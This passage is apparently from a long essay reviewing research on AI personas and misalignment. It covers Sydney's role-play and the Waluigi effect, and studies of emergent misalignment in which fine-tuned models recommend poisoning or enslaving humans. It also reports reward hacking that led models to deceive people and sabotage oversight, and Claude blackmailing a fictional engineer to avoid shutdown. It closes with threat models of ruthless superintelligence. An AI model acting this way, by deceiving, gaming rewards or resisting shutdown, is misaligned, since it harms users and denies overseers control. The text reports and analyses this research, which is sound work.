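*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, May 2023) attributes Sydney's behaviour to role-play rather than a second self. A chatbot's hidden instructions describe a character, and the model continues the dialogue as that character plausibly would. But the description is short and the conversation keeps adding to it, so a user can steer the model into a different part, deliberately or not. Fiction has plenty of rejected lovers and plenty of AIs that turn on people to protect themselves, and the model could draw on both when its user asked about love and forbidden wishes.

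Shanahan and colleagues add that the model doesn't choose a character in advance, as an actor would. They compare it to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot has supposedly thought of an object. If the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits, so it had never settled on one. Similarly, many characters fit the text of a conversation so far, and each new reply rules some out.

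On this view, a jailbreak is evidence that the training text contains disagreeable people, not that the model has an agenda. The model has no authentic voice beneath the characters it plays, and "it is role-play all the way down". The paper acknowledges that this is only partly reassuring, because a chatbot that can send email or use a bank account can defraud someone of real money even if it is only playing a role.

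The account has two weaknesses. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, and said it was unclear how far the metaphor applies after fine-tuning. It is also too easy to apply in hindsight, because almost any strange output is something some character would say. To be useful to engineers, it would have to help them predict when a model will leave its usual role.

### The Waluigi effect

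Nardo (2023) made a prediction of this sort in March 2023, in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-Post)*, and claimed that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the exact opposite out of it. The title refers to Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Luigi, a hero of Nintendo's Mario games.

Nardo gave three reasons. Rules tend to appear in text near examples of people breaking them, so a forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that someone there has discussed them. Specifying a character takes a lot of information, but after that, reversing the traits is enough to specify its opposite. And stories with a hero usually have an opposing villain, as *101 Dalmatians* has both kind dog lovers and Cruella de Vil.

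Nardo also conjectured that a chatbot could switch from a polite character to a rude one, but not back. A polite character is never rude, so one rude reply rules it out for good. Polite replies never rule out the rude character, because it is sometimes polite, so a long enough conversation should end in rudeness.

Readers of the post found a mistake in this argument. If the two characters are equally likely at the start and the rude one is polite half the time, each polite reply doubles the odds in favour of the polite character. After ten polite replies, the chance that the character is the rude one is 1 in 1,025. However long the conversation lasts, the chance that it ever includes a rude reply is at most 50%. Nardo agreed that the change isn't inevitable, although a model that can take in only a limited amount of text will eventually lose the early evidence of politeness. Nardo had also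 written that Bing never went back to being polite in the published examples, but it did so for Roose, at least while it recommended a rake.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, later proved a version of the effect mathematically. They treat a model as a blend of components, each of which gives a probability to every possible output *o*:

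P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

The exponents β are the components' weights, which add up to 1. If someone raises Luigi's weight but requires the blend as a whole to stay close to what it was, something has to offset the increase. In the simplest case, Waluigi is Luigi's exact opposite and the other components favour neither. If Luigi's weight then goes up by 0.10, and the blend may move only as far as an increase of 0.04 would take it, Waluigi's weight has to go up by about 0.06 or more.

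The proof depends on that requirement. Developers sometimes limit how far a round of training can move a model, but post-training as a whole is meant to change its behaviour a great deal, and then Waluigi doesn't have to grow. Lee and colleagues call their analysis a theoretical baseline and don't claim to have found a Waluigi in any particular model. They also proved that, for small changes, bringing Waluigi out and then suppressing it reduces bad outputs more than strengthening Luigi alone.

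### Measuring drift from the Assistant

By 2026, researchers could look for these characters in a model's internal activity. Lu and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic, studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five sets of instructions for each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and asked 240 questions under each set. For each role, they averaged each model's activity over the answers that played the role well enough. They also averaged its activity over answers in its ordinary character.

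They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical roles such as bard and leviathan to roles such as consultant and reviewer, with the ordinary Assistant near the consultant end. The "assistant axis" is the line from the average role to the Assistant. Pushing a model's activity away from the Assistant end made the model more likely to adopt another identity. When the researchers told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally gave its real one, but after a push it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes often led to mystical or theatrical prose.

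This looks more like Shanahan's many characters than Nardo's pairs. The traits at the end farthest from the Assistant include "enigmatic" and "dramatic" as well as "subversive", and an angel is about as far from the Assistant as a demon. Models could also move back toward the Assistant. In one conversation, a jailbreak turned Qwen into a dealer in insider information. After the user had asked enough ordinary questions about trading, Qwen's activity returned to the Assistant's range, and in half of the runs it then refused to help with a fake passport.

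To see what causes drift, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Models moved furthest when the user confided distress or pushed them to reflect on their own nature, while practical requests kept them near the Assistant end.

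Roose's conversation was emotional and included many questions about the chatbot's nature, while his request about the rake was practical. If Bing's model behaved like these three, the tone Microsoft pointed to explains more of its behavior than the length of the conversation, which Microsoft also cited. The five-turn limit would then have helped mainly by ending conversations before they turned to emotions or the chatbot's nature. However, Lu and colleagues did not test Bing's model, and they used simulated users.

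*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations and also found that length was not the main cause. The researchers collected 57 long working sessions, mostly in software engineering, from people using AI coding tools. They copied the sessions at various points and asked unrelated questions in each copy, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. A model might say it has no preferences in a fresh chat but pick Python after a long session. The researchers scored how much the replies sounded like an assistant's, from 0 to 3, and compared them with replies given after meaningless filler of the same length. In a test of 23 models on one session, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The drift was often present at the first measurement and did not grow steadily.

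These results conflict with the finding that coding keeps a model in character, but the two teams measured different things. Saying it likes Python is a much milder statement for a model to make than a declaration of love. Ding and colleagues define drift as a change in manner, without assuming any change in an underlying self. One short exchange reminding the model of its role restored the usual manner in nearly all the models they measured, though their control tests suggest that other interruptions might have worked too.

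Larger drift can be dangerous. Lu and colleagues gave models a role in one message and asked for something harmful in the next. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The role also mattered, as models playing a demon gave harmful replies more often than models playing an angel.

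Their remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the model's activity at one layer, *v* is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it and τ is the minimum. If the minimum is 5 and the position is 3, the program adds 2 units in the direction of the Assistant. If the position is 6, it does nothing. Capping activity at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence.

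### One network, many characters

Sydney's behavior outwardly resembled dissociative identity disorder in some ways. Sydney had its own name, tone and claims about itself, and could give way to the reference librarian within a single reply. But people with the disorder also have gaps in their memory, and switching between the two characters didn't cause such gaps. After advising Roose on rakes, the chatbot went back to talking about love because the whole conversation was still available to the model. Clearing the conversation does remove everything that came before, but it does so regardless of which character was speaking.

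More importantly, the disorder divides one person, whereas post-training picks a default from the many characters a model already has. Lu and colleagues compared Gemma before and after post-training and found that nearly identical directions separated the characters. Developers may not have fully defined the default. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an argument that the assistant is an underspecified fictional character, which the model fills in with patterns from its training. If so, a model that departs from the assistant role is not losing an earlier unity.

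A model also isn't limited to two roles. The researchers could elicit hundreds, and *Story Imprinting* found that fine-tuning can give the Assistant new traits. The same network also serves many people at once. While it was writing to Roose about love, it was presumably helping other testers plan their holidays, whereas a patient can't have different personalities in control in different places at the same time.

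### The case for a hidden self

If a chatbot has a hidden true self, safety researchers need to find out what it wants, and they can use jailbreaks and probing interviews to do so. Developers whose chatbot instead has a range of characters need to design the default one well and keep the model close to it. Anthropic takes the second approach, describing the models in the study as "only loosely tethered" to the Assistant. Testers would then need to cover many kinds of conversation, since good behaviour in short coding tasks is a poor guide to behaviour in a long talk about loneliness.

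A model's confession is poor evidence of a hidden self. Marks and colleagues report an experiment in which someone wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, including words about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued the text by giving the goal as making paperclips. An AI whose overriding goal is making paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. The opening words presupposed a secret, as Roose's question about a shadow self did, and the model supplied a familiar one. Models' accounts of themselves in therapy sessions raise the same problem.

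A stronger case for worry than one based on confessions starts from the view that the network uses the Assistant as a mask. Reinforcement learning can reward results, and a network trained heavily this way might come to pursue certain results whichever character it is producing. Shanahan and colleagues allowed for something like this when they wrote that fine-tuning might break down the distinction between the characters and the system that produces them.

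The assistant axis might not reveal such aims. The directions that distinguish characters account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in the three models' activity during ordinary chats. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and wording of the replies, but a model could stay close to the Assistant end while pursuing an aim that the axis doesn't measure. The researchers tested no frontier models, and they switched off step-by-step reasoning in Qwen, the only one of the three models that had it.

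An aim that belongs to the network, rather than to a character it plays, should show up in more than one character. Suppose a model plays a pirate in one conversation and a tax adviser in another, and both try to talk the user into giving the model wider access to a company's computers. Imitation would explain this badly, because pirates and tax advisers have no shared reason to want that access. If each character pursues only goals that fit its role, the characters are enough to explain what the model does.

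## Emergent misalignment: a psychopath or a learned persona?

Clearing the conversation got rid of Sydney, but in February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues described a change that carries over from one conversation to the next. They had fine-tuned language models to write insecure computer code, and the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad conduct that appears after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples.

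A model that recommends murder after being trained on bad code invites comparison with a psychopath. If the training gave the model something like a fixed disorder, a little more training should not cure it, and the stated purpose of the bad code should make no difference. If the model instead took on a persona it had learned from text, further training and the code's stated purpose could both matter a great deal.

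### From insecure code to poisoned muffins

Betley, who works at the non-profit Truthful AI, called the finding "totally accidental" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). His team had been studying whether models can describe their own tendencies. After the team fine-tuned models on risky choices, such as a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50, the models described their decision-making as "bold" and "risk-seeking", although the training examples never used words like "risk".

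The next dataset had 6,000 coding examples. Each paired an ordinary request, such as one for a function that copies a file, with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. After training on them, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press summary of the version published in *Nature*. When asked to rate itself out of 100, the model gave the security of its code 15 and its own alignment 40.

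The researchers first tried asking this model for a napalm recipe, which it refused to give. Then they asked harmless questions, such as what it wished for or what a bored person could do. It replied that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a user who'd had enough of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. The rates varied between models:

| Model | Malicious answers to unrelated questions |
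|---|---|
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | almost none |
| GPT-4o after fine-tuning | about 20% on selected questions, 5.9% on a larger set |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo after fine-tuning | some, at lower rates than GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o mini after fine-tuning | none, unless the question asked for code |

Models with public weights, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, also became misaligned. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) notes that the 20% comes from eight questions the researchers selected and the lower figure from 48 they had registered in advance. The lower figure is therefore the better estimate of how the model usually behaves. Even on the selected questions, about four in five answers were acceptable. Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, said of the models, "They're not coherent."

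Fine-tuning can wear away a model's safety training, as it may have done with Llama3 in the "brain rot" study, but that doesn't explain these answers. Betley and colleagues' code-trained models gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often than models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse anything. It showed no general misalignment until they fine-tuned it on bad advice.

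### The same code for a security course

In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the same insecure code but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code to use in a security course. Models fine-tuned on this version showed little of the broad misalignment.

The model learned to write the same flaws in both versions. If learning them had damaged the network in some general way, it should have done so in both. The versions differ in what the code suggests about its author. Giving a vulnerable program to someone who wanted a working one is careless or malicious, but giving it to a teacher is helpful. The model seems to have learned from the examples what sort of speaker would write them, and answered other questions as that speaker would. Anyone who says that the insecure code gave the model a psychopathic character has to explain why a sentence about teaching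 prevented it.

The control doesn't work as well on every model. Nadaf repeated it on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller model, and collected 400 answers from each fine-tuned copy. Copies trained on the ordinary insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time. Those trained on the teaching version of the code did worse, if anything, giving misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

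Nadaf detected an effect of the code's stated purpose on this model's training, but not on its behaviour. For each test question, Nadaf took one misaligned answer and one harmless answer, and calculated how far the first training step would shift the model's preference towards the misaligned one. The ordinary insecure code produced a larger shift than the teaching version in 69% of 75 groups of questions, but the difference was only about 7% of the shift that both versions shared.

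### A "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many components called features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most.

The team trained its autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity as it processed pre-training text, which gave about 2.1 million features. The search then went as follows:

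1. They gave 44 test questions to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, and picked out 1,000 features whose activity had risen.
2. They artificially raised each of these in the original GPT-4o to see whether it began to give malicious answers, and lowered it in the misaligned models to see whether they stopped.
3. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects and read the texts that activated them.

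The strongest of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. The team named it the "toxic persona" feature. When they raised its activation, ordinary GPT-4o answered like a comically evil character. When they lowered it, the misaligned models behaved much better. The change in this feature alone also correctly separated the aligned from the misaligned models among all those the team examined.

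This is strong evidence that the feature helps to cause the behaviour, because the behaviour changed when the researchers changed the feature. The name is an interpretation, though, and the other nine features make the overall pattern look less like psychopathy. Several concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice, sarcastic fan fiction and scathing reviews, and Hare's checklist has no item for sarcasm. Raising the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but not give more false information, which other features could make it do. The kind of bad conduct also varied with the training data. Models trained on code wrote more about control and violating privacy, and models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

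The team's explanation is that a model learns many personas in pre-training, some of them nasty. Fine-tuning on bad advice trains the network to make such advice more probable. One way to do this is to strengthen a persona that gives bad advice, which also strengthens the persona's other habits. After reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini sometimes named such a persona, mentioning a "bad boy persona", "AntiGPT" and DAN, the character from the ChatGPT jailbreaks. The reward was only a number and didn't describe a persona, so the model must have learned these personas earlier.

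In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later studied four other models with public weights and found similar features. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for the assistant's identity. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

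### Recovery after 120 examples

Wang and colleagues then tried to reverse the misalignment in a GPT-4o model that had been fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After they fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5% in the same number of training steps, even though the advice had nothing to do with programming. If the misalignment were a fixed disorder, so little training on an unrelated subject should not have nearly eliminated it.

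The recovery was less complete on a wider set of tests, where some kinds of misconduct had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suspect that training in another subject mainly stops the bad behaviour from spreading, without undoing what the model originally learned.

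*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes later experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which harmless retraining hid the misalignment from general tests but left it intact on questions that resembled the original training data. A company that retrained its model on harmless examples and then checked it with the usual eight questions could wrongly conclude that the problem had gone. The result also makes recovery after retraining weaker evidence for a persona. The model may have learned when to use a character as well as how, but someone who prefers the psychiatric comparison could say that it still has a disorder, which certain questions trigger.

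### Cheating with and without permission

Betley's team gave its models bad examples to copy. In late 2025, Anthropic showed that learning to cheat during training could also make a model misbehave more broadly. Its researchers trained a model on coding exercises that allowed reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task, like the invented coding assistant with its unrun tests. After learning to cheat, the model also behaved badly when giving medical advice or discussing its own goals. Tech.co, a technology news site, reported the researchers' explanation that the model had been praised for cheating and so learned that cheating and other misbehaviour were good.

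How far the effect spreads seems to depend on the kind of cheating. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming problems, it gave no malicious answers on their main test of misalignment, but it deceived people more and sabotaged oversight more. Monte MacDiarmid, one of the Anthropic researchers, suggested that the cheats in earlier training may have been minor enough to seem acceptable, whereas these clearly violated the spirit of the problem.

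Anthropic prevented the wider effect by changing the training instructions. The researchers told the model to reward hack whenever it could, saying this would help them understand their exercises. The model kept cheating in the exercises but behaved normally elsewhere. According to The Decoder, prompts that firmly prohibited cheating made models more likely to sabotage and lie.

This resembles the security-course control. Rewarding a cheat also rewards disobedience when cheating is banned, but a model that has permission to cheat is following instructions when it does so. If training had damaged the model's capacity for good behaviour, one sentence of permission would not have protected it. A human comparison might be an actor who plays a thief without becoming one, though the model has no life outside its training that would let it tell playing a thief from being one.

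Anthropic says it uses the method, called inoculation prompting, as a backstop in training Claude, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since drawn on the result in a wider argument about AI risk. But Dubiński and colleagues found that the method, like retraining, can hide misalignment that returns when a question resembles the training data.

### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. They argue that fine-tuned models behave badly on questions that resemble their training data, and less so the further a question is from it. They measured the distance before any harmful training took place:

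d = 1 − cos(x, c)

Here *x* is the original model's internal activity on a question, *c* is its average activity on the prompts in the harmful dataset, and cos measures how closely their directions match. The distance is 0 when *x* and *c* point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

The team fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations, and asked each one 822 questions that it could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Another AI model scored the answers for "evilness". The average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that evilness always fell as distance grew. The researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the result from the best-performing layer of each network, so predictions for a single question would be less accurate. But the same measurement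 on the models before harmful training gave only −0.07.

The researchers also changed the format of the datasets while keeping the content. Bad medical advice became computer functions that return bad medical advice, and insecure code became a chat about how to write a program. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. If training had given the model an evil character, there is no obvious reason why a change of format would reduce misalignment that much.

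For comparison, Li and colleagues told ordinary models to play an evil character. How evil the models' answers were was unrelated to distance, because the character was evil about everything. The team concludes that fine-tuning does not switch a model to an evil persona.

This is a good argument against a complete change of character, but the persona account does not depend on such a change. Evans had already said that the models gave nice answers most of the time. A model could draw on a nasty persona more when a question resembles the examples that strengthened it, much as Bing's chatbot moved into and out of a role as the subject of conversation changed.

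The two accounts disagree more directly about whether different kinds of bad training use the same internal structure. Li and colleagues extracted the direction in a model's activity that separates misaligned from aligned answers. The directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar in one model (0.77, where 1 means identical). The directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). When they removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice, the model became more misaligned.

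Nadaf's results suggest the opposite. Nadaf had an unmodified model read the same answers twice, telling it once that the speaker was dangerously reckless and once that the speaker was careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the model's activity showed how it represents the speaker. These differences overlapped heavily across four subjects, including code. Blocking the shared part during harmful fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the unmodified model raised the share to as much as 45.4%.

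Blocking the shared part also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the first result may only show that the model had learned nothing. The second is harder to explain without something like a persona, since that model had received no harmful training. Nadaf's evidence comes from a single model. A model may well have a general representation of reckless speakers that some datasets strengthen more than others. If so, the question of whether a model "is" a psychopath has no single answer, even for one network.

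### From "misaligned" to "evil"

Most journalists called these models evil rather than psychopathic. Quanta Magazine's headline described the AI as turning "Into Something Evil", and the article used the phrase "supervillain mode" but also reported the persona explanation and the successful retraining. *How AI models can optimise for malice*, a Financial Times column, quoted a blogger's phrase "general stereotypical evilness". Tech.co's headline on the Anthropic study said that an AI model "Turns 'Evil'", but the article explained the cause and the remedy.

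Calling a model "evil" is a moral judgement that doesn't identify a cause. The word describes the style of the answers fairly well, since they often read like a villain's lines, but readers learn nothing from it about who can produce such a model or how. The expert comments collected in Science Media Centre's *“Bad behaviour” begets “bad behaviour” in AI* do address this. Paul Röttger of the University of Oxford said that fine-tuning on harmless data practically never has this effect, and that people who want a model to misbehave can already train it to. Andrew Lensen of Victoria University of Wellington called for standards for testing and oversight, including legislation. Dorothea Kolossa of the Technical University of Berlin used a more psychological term, "toxic personality traits", but immediately defined these as patterns of misaligned activity in the network that researchers might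 isolate and reduce.

The vocabulary also appears in an official database, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. The entry *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models* (2025) says that models can develop harmful "personas" and, along with this label, gives the cause as flawed training data. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, and the OECD does not present it as an official view.

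In *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?*, Cooperman (2026) explicitly compares misaligned models to psychopaths and describes emergent misalignment as "A tiny bit of screwed-up data, generalized into malevolence". The models misbehaved more often when prompts resembled the training format, which reminds Cooperman of "triggers for a serial killer", though Cooperman admits to "forcing the analogy".

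Li and colleagues use the resemblance between prompts and training data to argue against a persona of any kind. In these models, the researchers had recently put the behaviour in by fine-tuning and could predict from the data which questions would bring it out, whereas a serial killer's trigger supposedly releases an urge that was already there. Cooperman also describes emergent misalignment as new goals that appear when a system becomes more capable, but GPT-4o became no more capable. Its answers changed because people had trained it on bad code.

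The essay raises a problem for the comparison by opening with the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen's argument that psychopathy is a "zombie idea". Larsen argues that people with the diagnosis do as well as anyone else in experiments on empathy, which conflicts with the studies that Nerantzi relies on. If Larsen is right, calling a model a psychopath explains something poorly understood by comparing it to a condition that may not exist.

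### Training models on stories about bad AI

Articles about evil AI can end up in the training data for future models. Some researchers worry that a model trained on many accounts of AIs betraying people will learn to predict the same behavior from an AI assistant, and then act that way itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training language models from scratch.

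Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which is small by current standards, and learned from about 550 billion tokens of text. One model read ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed almost everything about AI from that text, using a list of terms, such as "HAL 9000" and "machine learning", that flagged 9.3% of the pre-training documents. Two more read the ordinary text plus invented articles, stories and research papers, which made up about 1% of the total. One of these two read about AIs making harmful choices, and the other read about AIs making good ones.

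The researchers then asked the models to choose between two actions in each of a set of situations. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The invented documents covered 2,671 of these questions, which came from articles and podcasts about AI safety. Another 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action. The last column gives the rates on the article questions after the models had been trained as assistants and told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

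| Text about AI in pre-training | Article questions | Textbook questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Almost no text about AI | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Bad AIs added only at the very end | 74% | 68% | 43% |

A model that picks at random between two options would choose the harmful action 50% of the time. The model that read about bad AIs throughout its training was therefore close to chance, and the one that read ordinary text was nearly as close. Models clearly preferred the harmful action only when the bad documents came late in training. On the article questions, they chose it 67% of the time when the documents were scattered through the last 50 billion tokens, and 74% when the documents made up half of a final 1 billion tokens. When the researchers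 spread the documents through all of training, the good ones had a far larger effect than the bad ones.

Removing text about AI also helped, but the list removed neutral and technical writing as well as stories of killer robots, so the absence of bad examples may not account for all of the drop from 45% to 31%. After post-training, the model trained on text about bad AIs throughout did better than the one trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train out. They trained only one model of each kind, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

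The team also gave the models TRAIT, the personality test from the "brain rot" study. Before post-training, training on documents about good AIs lowered the psychopathy score. But the model with the lowest scores for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism was one whose training documents about AI were almost all about bad AIs. Post-training removed most of the differences. The psychopathy score would therefore have been a poor indicator of which documents about AI a model was trained on.

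All four main models became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad medical, financial or sports advice, even the one previously trained on text about good AIs. Training on text about villains doesn't always make a model misaligned, though. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same content did.

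Anthropic has applied the idea to much larger models. In an earlier test, Claude models acting as a company's email assistant sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, with hardly any tasks that involved using tools. In this unfamiliar setting, the model apparently treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories do. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

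The headline of Leistner (2026), *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, puts all the blame on the stories. Kutasov and colleagues say only that science fiction was the most likely source of the model's expectations, and the model relied on those expectations because of the gap in its safety training. The headline omits that gap, which was Anthropic's responsibility.

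In about 12,000 of Anthropic's new stories, an AI shows what the researchers call good "mental health" by setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories cut blackmail and similar misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Psychological vocabulary was useful because it gave the researchers an idea for training data that had nothing to do with blackmail. But they acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

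None of these experiments shows that calling an AI a psychopath makes later models worse. Tice and colleagues varied what the AIs in their documents did, not whether the documents described it in psychiatric terms, and they used billions of tokens aimed at the situations in their test. A few thousand articles about Norman or Sydney are tiny by comparison. If such articles have an effect, replacing "psychopathic" with "misaligned" may not reduce it much, because a model trained on them will still learn that an AI threatened someone.

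## "Ruthless sociopath" and "psychotic" AI as threat models

In early 2026, two writers used psychiatric terms to describe AI systems that did not yet exist. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, predicts that artificial superintelligence will be callous and deceitful unless someone makes a technical breakthrough. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, rejects predictions of that kind but worries that a powerful AI could develop a personality that people would call psychotic or paranoid in a human. Each description is part of a threat model, an account of how a system could cause harm, which researchers use to decide what to test and guard against. The two writers want different research because Byrnes traces the danger to the algorithm, while Amodei traces it to what a model learns from text.

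### Why Byrnes expects a sociopath

By superintelligence, Byrnes means AI that could run innovative companies for years on its own or invent whole new sciences. His argument has four steps:

1. An AI would almost never achieve such things by acting at random, so something has to explain how it finds actions that work.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI imitates skilled humans, or it is a consequentialist agent, which searches for whatever actions best bring about a goal.
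3. An AI that imitates people is not ruthless by default, because most people are not. An AI that searches is ruthless unless its programmers prevent it, and nobody yet knows how to do that.
4. Imitation can't take an AI far beyond what humans have already worked out, so superintelligence will need search.

Byrnes exempts today's language models, so quoting his title as a description of ChatGPT or Claude misuses it. He thinks these models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation and are therefore not sociopaths by default. In his view, either they will never reach superintelligence and a different kind of AI eventually will, or someone will modify them to rely on search. He expects the first, and his own research concerns "brain-like" systems that learn by reinforcement and plan ahead.

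The claim that search is ruthless comes from experience with older AI. In a later essay, *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), Byrnes retells the story of a student who evolved a program to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. The program won by default because it requested moves so far away that the opposing program crashed. The student's code rewarded winning and contained nothing about fair play. Byrnes thinks kinder objectives go wrong in the same way. An AI rewarded for a person's happiness might forcibly drug them, and one penalised for lying might learn only to avoid getting caught.

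Byrnes believes that human brains also choose actions by reinforcement and search, but that evolved social instincts keep most people from being ruthless. He therefore thinks there is probably a way to keep AI from being ruthless too.

Byrnes calls an AI a "sociopath" if it has no concern for people for their own sake. Such an AI can make mistakes and have many goals at once. One that aimed to make a varied mixture of paperclips and staples would be as dangerous as one that aimed to make only paperclips. The comparison is close to Nerantzi's analogy, except that Byrnes uses it to predict behaviour.

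### Amodei's unstable personalities

Amodei is also concerned with AI that outperforms the best human experts, but he expects it to resemble today's language models. He describes the usual case for inevitable disaster as the claim that a model trained on many tasks will learn to seek power everywhere, including at humanity's expense, because power helps with almost any task. Amodei thinks people have mistaken this vague argument for a proof. The argument depends on a model pursuing one narrow goal in a clean, consequentialist way, whereas Anthropic's research on personas suggests that models have many humanlike motivations. Post-training can teach a model how to do a task as well as what to achieve.

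Despite this variety, Amodei isn't confident that models will be safe. A model might rebel because it was trained on so much science fiction about AI rebellions. It might take a moral idea to an extreme and conclude that humanity deserves extermination for eating animals, or decide that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players. It might also develop a personality that is "psychotic, paranoid, violent, or unstable". Amodei qualifies this description in brackets with "or if they occurred in humans would be described as", which makes it an analogy with human patients and leaves open whether a model can have a disorder.

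Of these examples, only the video game closely resembles a delusion. An AI that killed people because of a moral argument could be lucid. All the examples involve coherent, persistent and destructive behaviour, and Amodei says he doesn't need a specific story about how it would arise. This makes his view more plausible than a prediction of one particular disaster, but also harder to test, since almost any serious misconduct would fit it.

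Amodei suggests that even a desire for power could be part of a persona, as some people enjoy being evil masterminds more than they care about the plan. He mentions psychopathy only as one example of why some people do great harm, alongside trauma, grievances and bad incentives. Byrnes sees callousness as the normal result of building AI by search, while Amodei sees it as one of many ways in which training might go wrong.

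### Reward design or character training

Byrnes wants researchers to study how to design reward functions, the code that calculates an AI's reward. He has spent years on this, partly trying to work out how the human brain produces compassion. He suggests putting the words "ruthlessly maximize" in front of any proposed reward. For example, if a supervisor rewards an AI by pressing an "approve" button, a ruthless AI might kidnap the supervisor's children to force the supervisor to keep pressing it. Using a second AI as the judge doesn't solve the problem, because a capable agent with enough practice would learn to fool the judge.

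Programmers can currently correct such systems after they misbehave, because a system like a tic-tac-toe program can't do any real damage in the meantime. Byrnes expects a more capable system to foresee the correction and prevent it.

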